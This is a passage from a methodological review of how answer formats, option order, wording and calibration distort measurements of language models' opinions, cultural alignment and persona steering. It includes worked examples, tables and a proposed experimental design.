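(The middle two rows measure the spread of three averages, and the other two measure a difference between two, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.)

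The effect of reasoning ranges from almost zero (attitudes to hierarchy) to 0.770 (long-term versus short-term thinking). This artifact varies so much by topic that no single correction could remove it. Its cause is also uncertain. The prompt's instructions were to reason before rating, but its template put the rating first, so some models may have chosen a rating and then justified it. Changing the role from hiring manager to applicant is a form of persona prompting, so that row doesn't measure a format artifact.

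### Can a few issues stand in for a culture?

For the extrapolation test, the models answered a 24-question values survey as if they were people from 65 countries. Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. The new groups matched the original ones barely better than chance when they were based on few dimensions, but the match rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, where 1 is perfect.

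The same thing happened with real survey data from those countries, so the result shows the risk of judging a culture by one or two dimensions. It isn't evidence of a defect in language models. The rise to 0.8 is little reassurance, because the reference groups are based on all six dimensions and the match has to reach 1 once the smaller set includes all six.

### What the steering test measured

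Khan and colleagues then steered the models toward the 15 countries and divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. A ratio of 1 would mean the models were, on average, as close to the countries as the countries were to each other. The ratio was 6.14 with an ordinary persona prompt and 1.94 with a prompt containing examples, which software had optimized on half of the questions. They concluded that people from other countries are better stand-ins for a country than a model steered toward it.

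This test measures absolute fit, although it's labeled as a test of steerability. Without a comparison to unsteered answers, we can't tell from the ratios how far the prompts moved the models, or even in which direction. The large difference between the two prompts' results does suggest that prompting has a considerable effect.

The comparison also seems to treat a country as the average of many people's answers, while each model gave close to one fixed answer per question because the temperature was 0. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that always taking the most likely token, as temperature 0 does, misestimates both average alignment and the distribution of answers. A single real person would also do badly on this test. If a country's answers split 10/20/40/30, one respondent is typically about 0.31 from the national average. If 0.114 is the spread of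 national averages on a question, two countries are typically 0.16 apart, so the respondent's ratio would be about 2, roughly the same as the optimized prompt's.

By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 6.14 would put the models 0.99 from the human averages on a typical question, where the maximum distance is 1. That is hardly possible, so at least one of the published figures probably measures something other than what it appears to. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios.

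### Choosing a scale to get a result

The last experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* shows how a researcher could pick a format to support a conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues had used forced choices to argue that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. In this experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without steering, to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, using all pairs of 11 countries in both orders.

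GPT-4o favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When given a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

The size of the preference therefore depends completely on whether the format offers a neutral option. The forced ranking may still be meaningful, because a model trained to treat all lives as equal might choose "No preference" whenever it can but have a consistent leaning when it can't. A researcher could test this by checking whether the ranking stays the same in another format without a neutral option. Khan and colleagues' forced-choice version is only an approximate replication of Mazeika and colleagues' work, because it averages ratings instead of calculating exchange rates between lives.

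They recommend that researchers register their experiments in advance and have others try to break the results. They acknowledge that their own experiments are limited and that cultural evaluations may still work in specific circumstances.

### Replies and follow-ups

There seems to be no published rebuttal, but Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, object that Khan and colleagues treated instability as a single phenomenon, and they separate random variation from sensitivity to wording. They gave 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two scales, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. The prompts, which used 30 wordings and three tones, told the models to answer as a human being and did not name a country.

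For each model and question, they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

For each question, the numerator of the ratio is the standard deviation across repeated runs plus the standard deviation across wordings. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

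That happened in 49 of 117 cases, including 6 of GPT-4o's 10 questions. Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. Two of the twelve models refused too many questions to be placed on the map, but the other ten all landed in its self-expressive half, as earlier GPT models had. The changes of wording therefore shifted the models' exact positions but not their general lean toward Western values.

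The ratio tests how well the scores rank models. Because its "signal" is the difference between these 12 models, a group of very similar models would get high ratios even if each answered quite consistently. The ratio also describes a single run with a single wording, so an average over many wordings should be more reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad didn't change the answer format, so their results extend the criticism to wording but don't retest Khan and colleagues' format effects.

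A 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, summarized in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), compared values measured through token probabilities, the probability of whole passages, and free text. It found that small changes to the input affected all three measures. The measured values also correlated only weakly with the models' behavior in situations involving those values. A score that stays the same across formats may therefore still predict behavior poorly.

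### A ranking that reverses on OpinionQA

Ksenia Merzlyakova, Sebastian Padó and Franziska Weeber tested the ranking of models more directly in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave 158 gender-related OpinionQA questions to three small models, without steering, and compared the answers with those of the American public. Each question appeared in three formats:

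- Closed: the model chose one of the original options, in up to six orders.
- Likert: the model rated its agreement with a separate statement for each option, on scales with 2 to 10 points.
- Open: the model answered in its own words, and a larger model assigned the answer to an option.

The table gives the study's composite Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance from the human answers. Lower is better.

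| Model | Closed | Likert | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.317 | 0.171 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.409 |

Mistral is best in the closed format and worst in the Likert format, and Gemma is the opposite. A researcher choosing a model to represent public opinion would pick a different one depending on the format. The open ranking is much closer to the closed one. Gemma is last in both, and the confidence intervals of the other two models overlap in the open format. (The paper's text places the open distances between the closed and Likert ones, but its own results have them highest for all three models.)

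Switching Gemma from the closed format to the Likert format changes its Wasserstein distance by 0.21, while the best and worst models in the closed format differ by only 0.065. Reordering the options affects Gemma much less. On four-option questions, its distance ranged from 0.267 to 0.285 across orders.

Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that part of the Likert advantage comes from how they turned ratings into a distribution. They averaged the model's agreement with each statement, then divided by the total so that the results added up to 1. For example, if the human answers split 40/30/20/10 and the model always picks the first option in the closed format, its total variation distance from the humans is 0.60. If the same model rates its agreement with the four statements at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, dividing by the total gives 45/30/15/10, and the distance falls to 0.05. The model still prefers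 the first option, but it looks far better aligned because it can now partly agree with several options at once.

A model that gave every statement the same rating would get an even distribution, which often scores well. Comparing the Likert results with a uniform guess would show how much of the advantage comes from this effect, but the paper doesn't report it.

The conversion can't fully explain the reversal, because all three models went through it. The models must also differ in how they use rating scales. Larger models may be less sensitive to format, and the experiment doesn't show whether steering gains would also reverse.

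### The prompt-steerability indices

An index that measures movement from an unsteered baseline should be less vulnerable to these problems. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues built one for steering by prompt in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024). They tested six older models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits and views, such as agreeableness and the belief that the ends justify the means. To steer a model, they gave it one or several statements as principles to follow. They then showed it other statements on the same topic and asked whether it would say them.

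From the yes-or-no answers, they estimated a distribution for how likely the model was to answer in the positive direction, for example agreeably. Call this distribution $p$ before steering and $p_k$ after steering with $k$ statements. Let $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ be the distributions if every answer went in the positive or the negative direction. With $W$ for the Wasserstein distance, the positive index is

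$$\gamma_k^{+}=\frac{W(p,\hat p^{+})-W(p_k,\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

This is simpler than it looks. If the questions carry the same total weight before and after steering, every distance is a difference between two averages, and the formula reduces to

$$\gamma_k^{+}=s_k-s_0$$

where $s_0$ and $s_k$ are the shares of answers in the positive direction before and after steering. (Questions with more reliable labels count for more.) If steering raises the share from 40 to 65 percent, the index is 0.25.

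A model that already answers in the positive direction has little room for a higher score. Unsteered Llama 3 8B averaged 0.978 on agreeableness, so its positive index couldn't exceed about 0.02, while its negative index could approach 1. Miehling and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer in the negative direction. Some of that difference comes from baselines like this one, and the researchers recognize resistance to steering as a separate cause.

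The baseline depends on the format. The researchers compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and count the higher one as the answer, so a shift from 49 to 51 percent "yes" changes the result but a shift from 51 to 99 percent does not. They use equal numbers of positive and negative statements, so a model that always says "yes" scores 0.5 and doesn't appear to lean either way.

Balancing the statements removes the false lean, but a habit of saying "yes" can still distort the measured size of a steering effect. Suppose a model would give the agreeable answer 90 percent of the time, but on half of the questions it says "yes" regardless of the statement. Its measured share of agreeable answers is 70 percent. If steering only stops this habit, the share rises to 90 percent, and the index is 0.20 even though the underlying trait hasn't changed.

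Miehling and colleagues also tried having the models write their answers in a fixed format. Many models followed the format much less reliably once the prompt contained steering statements. This artifact changes with steering, so it would not cancel out in a comparison of steered and unsteered written answers.

The researchers made one informal check in free text, asking Llama 3 8B whether it often starts arguments. When steered with agreeable principles, it said no, and with disagreeable ones, it said it loved to stir up trouble, so steering still shifted its answers in the expected direction. Without steering, the model had a near-perfect agreeableness score in the yes-or-no format, but in free text it replied that it was a digital assistant with no personal opinions. This leaves no comparable baseline for measuring the size of the shift. No one seems to have retested the indices systematically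 in another format.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), a study of emotions, gives some idea of what a retest might find. It scored steering methods on both free text and self-report questions. Simple prompts produced the intended emotion in 68 to 75 percent of free-text answers, and prompts with examples did so in 91 to 94 percent, but both scored 100 percent in self-report. One steering-vector method reached 39 to 54 percent in free text but 0 percent in self-report. Prompts beat the vector in both formats, but a researcher using only self-report would have concluded that the vector had no effect.

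### Which properties held?

Testing direction or size requires steered and unsteered answers in both formats, and few comparisons have them. In the table, "untested" means there is no known test of that property in a second format. A dash means the property doesn't apply, for example because the study had no human answers to match.

| Score | Original format | Second format | Direction | Ranking | Size | Absolute fit |
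|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA steerability (Santurkar and colleagues) | First-token probabilities | None with steering | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GlobalOpinionQA country prompts (Durmus and colleagues) | Token probabilities | None on the same model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GPT-5 country alignment (Liu and colleagues) | Stated percentages | None on the same model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
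| GlobalOpinionQA answers, unsteered (Khan and colleagues) | Option numbers | Full text; reversed options | – | Untested | – | Shifts often exceeded country differences |
| OpinionQA alignment, unsteered (Merzlyakova and colleagues) | Closed | Likert; open | – | Reversed in Likert, similar in open | – | Did not hold |
| Distributional alignment (Meister and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Stated percentages; sequences | Untested | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 swapped places | Untested | Did not hold |
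| Persona-prompted groups (Williams and colleagues) | Written options | Flipped scale | Untested | Liberals and conservatives swapped places | Untested | Untested |
| Gap for unusual personas (Liu, Diab and Fried) | Free text | Multiple choice, unsteered only | Untested | Untested | Untested | – |
| Political question wording (*Framing the Narrative*) | Multiple choice | Free text | Held | Similar for terms, not for premises | Did not hold | – |
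| Value steering after one-sided training (Dierking and colleagues) | Multiple choice | Free text | Often failed only in multiple choice | Unclear | Not comparable | – |
| Prompt-steerability indices (Miehling and colleagues) | Yes or no | Free text, one trait in one model | Held in that check | Untested | Untested | – |
| Emotion steering (*Psychological Steering in LLMs*) | Self-report | Free text | Held for prompts, not for the vector | Prompts beat the vector in both | Did not hold | – |
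| Ways of building steering vectors (Im and Li) | Multiple choice | Free text, with new vectors | Held on average | Best method mostly the same | Did not hold | – |
| Multiple-choice steering vectors (Raj) | Multiple choice | Free text | Held both ways only for sycophancy | Untested | Not comparable | – |

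## Which protocols reduce the artifacts?

Few researchers have measured the same steering effect in two formats, but many have tried to make a single format more reliable. Some of their remedies aim to bring a model's answers closer to those of human respondents, while others aim to keep the answers from changing with the layout of the question. A protocol can achieve one of these goals without the other.

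### Eight ways to collect an answer

Ahnert and colleagues made the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated survey responses. They used persona prompts to make ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) answer as individual survey participants. The models were versions of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, which newer models have since replaced. The total counts each of the two Qwen models twice because they ran both with and without reasoning.

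Three of the four surveys covered vote choice, in the 2016 American election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections. The fourth had seven questions about social change from the American Trends Panel. Each question had four versions, with the options either in full text or with an index such as A, B and C, and in either the original or reversed order.

The table compares the eight methods. The columns for individuals and groups show how many standard deviations better each method did than first-token probabilities, after adjusting for the survey, the model and the version of the options. The "Agreement" column covers the largest models, which have 32 to 70 billion parameters.

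| Method | How it works | Individuals | Groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Read the probabilities of the options in the first token | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Restricted first token | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Read the next token after "My answer is" | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | The model writes one option, with all other answers blocked | 1.54 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
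| Restricted reasoning | The model writes its reasoning, then one option | 1.58 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | The model writes a percentage for every option | 1.44 | 1.43 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then an option | The model writes freely, then assigns its own text to an option | 1.44 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then percentages | The model writes freely, then turns its text into percentages | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

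To measure accuracy for individuals, Ahnert and colleagues compared each simulated answer with the real participant's answer. Restricted choice did best on all three vote-choice surveys, but restricted reasoning did best on the American Trends Panel, which puts it very slightly ahead in the combined figures. Restricted choice takes much less computing time.

The group-level evaluation combined individual answers by traits such as sex, age or state and compared the results with the human distributions. Verbalized distributions did best on three of the four surveys, while free text followed by percentages was slightly better for the 2025 German election. The gains over first-token probabilities also depended on the survey. For the American election, no method was significantly better than first-token probabilities, and two methods that produce a single answer per person were significantly worse.

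Reasoning didn't consistently help the two Qwen models. Listing the options in full text generally worked better than indexing them, which fits the evidence on label bias.

Restricted choice did well with individuals partly because invalid replies counted as wrong answers, and this method can't produce them. The software, instead of the prompt, forces the model to choose, so this method also hides whether the model would have refused. Every prompt contained a persona, so the results don't show which method measures a steering effect most accurately.

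### Why agreement is not accuracy

The agreement column shows how consistently a method gave the same answer for the same person across the four versions of the options. It uses Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The scores of 0.74 for restricted choice and 0.76 for free text mean each method was fairly consistent with itself, but the two methods could still have given different answers from each other.

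Nor does a consistent answer have to be right. Suppose two groups are equally large, and everyone in a group has the same persona. In one group 80 percent vote for X and 20 percent for Y, and in the other it is the reverse. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model | Agreement across versions | Individuals correct | Total variation distance for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the group's favorite | 1.00 | 80% | 0.20 |
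| Always names the other candidate | 1.00 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Picks at random, 80/20 in favor of the group's favorite | 0.36 | 68% | 0.00 |

The second model has perfect agreement because it gives the same answer for a given person on every draw, but that answer is usually wrong. The third reproduces both groups exactly but has low agreement, because its answer for a given person changes from one draw to the next. Ahnert and colleagues similarly note that a persona gives limited information about a person, and their data include a strong Democrat in California who voted for Trump. Perfect agreement may therefore be undesirable.

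A researcher can separate random variation from a format artifact by asking the same question several times in the same format. If repeated answers agree at 0.90 but answers across formats agree at 0.50, the format is changing the answers. If both figures are 0.50, the format may have no effect.

### Balancing the options and removing label bias

The usual remedy for an order effect is to ask each question with its options in several orders, which requires more calls to the model. Rotating the options so that each appears once in every position multiplies the number of calls by the number of options, $k$. Using every possible order multiplies it by $k!$, which is 24 for four options. For ordered scales, the practical choice is to use the original order and its reverse, which only doubles the calls. Averaging the probabilities from both orders can still make a steering effect look too small,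 as the earlier log-odds example showed.

On a fixed budget, balancing the orders often works better than repeating one order. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 reached 60.9 percent agreement with six samples in one order and 62.5 percent with three samples in balanced orders, at the same cost. They also cite evidence that telling a model about the shuffling, or having it reason first, doesn't remove the bias.

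Another protocol is to leave out the option letters. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on multiple-choice knowledge questions, which Didenko and colleagues summarize, this lowered a measure of selection bias from 5.5 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 in Falcon 7B. However, the researcher then has to score the text of each option, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points on one test and 7.0 on another. These tests didn't involve steering.

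PriDe, the correction for letter preferences that *Look at the Text* tested, is also by Zheng and colleagues. It rotates the options on a small sample of questions, calculates the average preference for each letter, and applies the correction to the remaining questions. If $\pi_i$ is the preference for letter $i$ and $c_i$ the preference for the option printed beside it, the method assumes

$$P(i)\propto \pi_i\,c_i$$

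Suppose a model gives "A" 60 percent and "B" 40 percent, but its letter preference alone would give them 75 and 25 percent. Dividing each answer's percentage by its letter-preference percentage gives 0.8 and 1.6, or 33 and 67 percent after rescaling, so the corrected result favors option B.

PriDe takes far fewer calls than full rotation. For 1,000 questions with four options, full rotation takes 4,000 calls. Estimating the letter preference on 50 of those questions takes 200 calls, and the other 950 take one call each, so PriDe takes 1,150. But PriDe requires token probabilities and assumes that the letter preference is the same on every question. In a steering study, the researcher should estimate the preference separately with and without the persona, because steering may change it.

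### Converting answers after the fact

Some methods keep the question the same but change how replies are scored. Semantic-similarity mapping, for example, turns a free-text reply into a distribution over a scale without using a model as a judge. The researcher writes a reference statement for each point on the scale, such as "I would definitely buy this". Software then converts the reply and the statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how similar the reply is to each statement.

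Maier and colleagues tested this on 57 surveys about personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. Suchecki and Florès report in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) that the method reproduced people's ranking of the products by purchase intent at about 90 percent of the reliability of repeated human surveys, and that it produced realistic distributions of responses. Rating a toothpaste is quite different from taking a position on abortion, so the method would need a separate test on political opinions.

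The method removes the order effect by leaving the answer options out of the prompt. It assumes that similarity in meaning reflects the position a reply takes. This could fail for replies such as "I support the ban" and "I oppose the ban", which share a topic and most of their words. Refusals also have to be removed first, because every text has some similarity to every statement and even a refusal would get a distribution.

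The rule for converting similarities into percentages also affects the measured opinion. Suppose a reply's similarities to five reference statements are 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.72. Dividing each by the total gives a nearly even split, from 21 percent down to 19. Subtracting the lowest value from each before dividing gives 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percent. The same reply can therefore make the model look undecided or show a clear leaning, depending on the rule.

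*Supervised calibration* uses real survey answers to correct a model's distributions. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested it on 15 older models, with and without demographic persona prompts. They trained a regression to predict the human share for each answer option from the model's share, then applied it to questions not used in training. They rescaled the results to add up to 100 percent.

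The table shows the average alignment of five of the models over three surveys, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Prompt and format | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, five sampled answers | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Persona, five sampled answers | 64.0 | 84.7 |
| No persona, stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Persona, stated percentages | 81.1 | 86.2 |

Calibration nearly closes the gap of about 17 points between the formats. Kambhatla and colleagues found that as few as one to ten real answer distributions can be enough. This makes calibration a practical remedy for researchers who have some human data and want to estimate the missing answers.

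Regression is a poor way to measure steering because much of the gain can come from flattening the distribution. For the group whose answers split 10/20/40/30, suppose steering moves a model from always choosing option 1 to always choosing option 3, and a regression turns 100 percent into 40 and 0 percent into 20.

| | Alignment before steering | Alignment after steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
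| Not calibrated | 0.367 | 0.767 | 0.400 |
| Calibrated | 0.767 | 0.900 | 0.133 |

Calibration raises both scores but removes two thirds of the apparent steering effect. After calibration, even the model that always chose the group's least popular answer scores 0.767. Mixing stated percentages with token probabilities, as *Speak vs. Know* proposed, can also obscure what steering changed. A steering study should report the uncorrected scores.

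Correct percentages on every question also don't guarantee realistic respondents. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of 100 answers from six persona-prompted models with those of real people. They measured how far human respondents were from the nearest simulated one, relative to the distance between humans. A score of 1 means the simulated sample matches people as well as another human sample would. On the World Values Survey, the models scored 1.20 to 1.28, and correcting the percentages on each question lowered the scores only to between 1.13 and 1.15. A simple statistical model that also captured the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04.

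### When a stable ranking hides a bias

The GYROval benchmark by Didenko and colleagues tests whether models keep the same ranking when the situation changes, rather than trying to correct the scores. Each of its 224 items describes a scenario with two defensible actions. One action is more secular or more emancipative, which means favoring personal freedom and equality over obedience. The items combine seven topics, eight aspects of these values and four roles, in which the model gives advice, acts for a user, chooses on someone's behalf or judges someone's behavior.

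Twenty models that were not steered toward a group chose the secular or emancipative action 57 percent of the time when acting for a user and 80 percent when judging someone else. The models' rankings were more similar across roles, topics, languages and temperatures than chance would produce, but far from identical. T-lite, for example, ranked 19th on emancipative values in one role and 4th in another.

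The main test kept the options in a fixed order. An automated check could identify the secular or emancipative action in 141 items, and that action was the second option in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would score too high on every topic and in every role. Because this bias keeps the model's rank the same, it would make the benchmark look more reliable. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its sample size and effect sizes weren't recorded.

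The benchmark also shows that repeating a question can add little information. Most models answered each item 30 times at temperature 0, and the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5 percent of the time. The 6,750 replies per model were therefore little more informative than 225 would have been. Asking each item once in each option order would have taken 450 calls and also tested for order effects. Didenko and colleagues plan to rerun some of the models in both orders. They recommend checking whether each position gets half of the choices overall and how often swapping the options changes the answer.

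### A statistical test for prompts that vary

Varying the wording can make the usual significance tests find false differences too often. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, showed this with persona-prompted models that answered yes or no to buying a product. They wrote 50 versions of a message about sneakers and split them in half. Both halves advertised the same product, so a test at the 5 percent level should find a difference about 5 percent of the time. In the worst cases, two standard tests found a difference more than 80 percent of the time.

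These tests treat each persona as independent evidence. But one phrase can make all the personas more willing to buy, so 50 personas who react to the same phrase provide much less evidence than 50 independent people.

Helm and Priebe's test treats the wording as the unit of evidence. For each of $M$ wordings, the researcher calculates the difference $d_j$ between the two conditions, averaged over all personas. The overall result is

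$$T=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}d_j$$

If the conditions don't really differ, each $d_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The researcher flips the signs at random many times, recalculating $T$ each time. The p-value is the share of these recalculated values that are at least as far from zero as the observed $T$.

The test needs at least six wordings to reach significance at the 5 percent level. Five wordings have only 32 possible sign patterns, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are always at least as extreme as the real result, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25 percent, when all the patterns count equally. Six wordings can reach 3.1 percent, but only if all six differences point the same way. With eight, the result can be significant even if one small difference points the other way. Helm and Priebe also found that, in nearly every model, 20 wordings with five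 repeats detected real differences better than five wordings with 20 repeats.

The study didn't compare steered with unsteered opinions, but its method can also be applied with "persona" and "no persona" as the two conditions. Wording effects that shift both conditions equally then cancel out, so the test has to account only for wordings that make the persona more or less effective.

The same test can compare two formats. For each wording, $d_j$ becomes the steering effect in multiple choice minus the steering effect in free text. A significant result means the size of the effect depends on the format. The test still treats the survey questions as fixed, so the researcher should also resample the questions to see how much the result depends on a few of them.

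### Software for running the checks

QSTN (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) is a free Python package that automates many of these variations. It can reverse or shuffle the options, change their labels, add or remove a middle option, and remove the refusal option. It can also add typos and paraphrase the questions. It collects answers as token probabilities, restricted choices, stated percentages or free text, and parses the replies. It also has an interface for people who don't write code. Ahnert and colleagues used QSTN for their experiments.

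The package also controls whether the model sees one question at a time or a whole questionnaire. Kreutner and colleagues tested this with ten models and personas based on 7,530 participants in an American election survey. The models rated their feelings toward 16 groups on a scale from 0 to 100. Putting all 16 questions in one prompt cut Llama 3.3 70B's run time from about 3 hours 22 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes. It also reduced the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the human distributions from 14.7 to 13.6 points. For Gemma 3 4B, however, the distance rose from 16.4 to 17.6.

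Kreutner and colleagues recommend asking all the questions in a single prompt by default, if tests confirm that this works for the model and task. For a steering study, asking each question separately is safer, because a model's earlier answers could influence its later ones and strengthen or weaken the persona. QSTN makes it easy to compare these protocols, but the researcher still has to decide what to compare and include an unsteered condition.

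### A design that crosses steering with format

A study can measure how steering depends on format by asking the same questions in every combination of the two. The following design uses 100 survey questions with ordered options and known human answers. The model answers each question with and without a persona, in eight wordings and four formats:

- Forced choice: the model must name one of the options, written out in full without letters.
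- Choice with a way to decline: the same list, plus an option not to answer.
- Stated percentages: the model estimates how the group, or the general public in the unsteered condition, would answer.
- Free text: the model answers in its own words, and a model judge codes the reply.

The first three formats present the options in both the original and the reversed order. Free text has no options to reverse, but the judge is also a language model and may have order effects, so it codes each reply twice, with its categories in opposite orders. The judge should not see the persona, and any opening such as "As a conservative" should be removed before coding.

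Each format needs one call for every combination of question, steering condition, wording, order and repeat. For forced choice, this is 100 × 2 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 9,600 calls.

| Format | Orders | Repeats | Calls to the tested model | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 2 | 3 | 9,600 | – |
| Choice with a way to decline | 2 | 3 | 9,600 | – |
| Stated percentages | 2 | 1 | 3,200 | – |
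| Free text | – | 6 | 9,600 | 19,200 |
| Total | | | 32,000 | 19,200 |

The full study takes 51,200 calls, and each additional persona adds 25,600. A pilot with one repeat per order (and two for free text) needs 12,800 calls to the tested model and 6,400 to the judge. The pilot may be enough to estimate an average steering effect, but it gives only 16 replies per question and condition, which is too few to estimate a distribution precisely.

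To calculate the steering effect, the researcher scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is the end of the scale that the target group favors more than the general public does. Without this step, questions whose scales run in opposite directions would cancel out. For format $f$ and wording $j$, with $Q$ questions, the effect is

$$E_{f,j}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\bar{x}^{\text{steered}}_{q,f,j}-\bar{x}^{\text{unsteered}}_{q,f,j}\right)$$

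Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the answers that take a position. Refusals get their own columns, because dropping them or scoring them as midpoints can create or hide an effect. The eight values of $E_{f,j}$ then go into the sign-flip test.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Format | Refusals, unsteered | Refusals, steered | Effect, original order | Effect, reversed order |
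|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Choice with a way to decline | 55% | 10% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Stated percentages | 0% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Free text | 70% | 15% | 0.11 | – |

Steering moves the answers toward the target in every format. A study that used forced choice in a single order could have reported an effect of either 0.06 or 0.24, depending on the order. It would also have missed the large drop in refusals, which users might notice more than the change in the answers. The free-text effect should be interpreted cautiously because the model took a position in only 30 percent of its unsteered replies (see the two middle columns), and those replies may not be typical. The effect on stated percentages is a difference between two estimates of other people's opinions, so it should be reported in the table but not averaged with the effects from the other formats.

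If the study also reports alignment, it should compare the scores before and after steering with the score of a uniform guess for the same questions and group. Computing this baseline requires no model calls.

### What studies did in autumn 2026

In an autumn 2026 study of persona-prompted models, Kumagae and Kaneko shuffled the options of questions that have no natural order and left ordered scales as they were. They also randomized the order of the questions and of the persona's attributes, and gave each simulated respondent one of three instruction formats and one of three persona formats. This spreads many artifacts across the sample but doesn't measure the size of each.

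Suchecki and Florès gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini detailed personas based on 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey. They report keeping the answer options in the same order throughout. They also listed the persona's attributes in one order, with personal values last, and acknowledge as a limitation that the results may partly reflect this layout.

All 15 questions in this study used ordered scales, so the relevant check would have been to reverse the scales. That could help explain, for example, why GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 88.6 percent of the personas when asked about interest in politics. Shuffling unordered options, as Kumagae and Kaneko did, wouldn't have changed this study.

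The fixed order is less of a problem for the main finding, which is that the personas accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in those of the real participants. A constant preference for one end of the scale would shift all the answers in the same direction, but it wouldn't by itself make them depend more on the persona. The fixed order is a bigger problem for the average answers, where that preference could be mistaken for an opinion.
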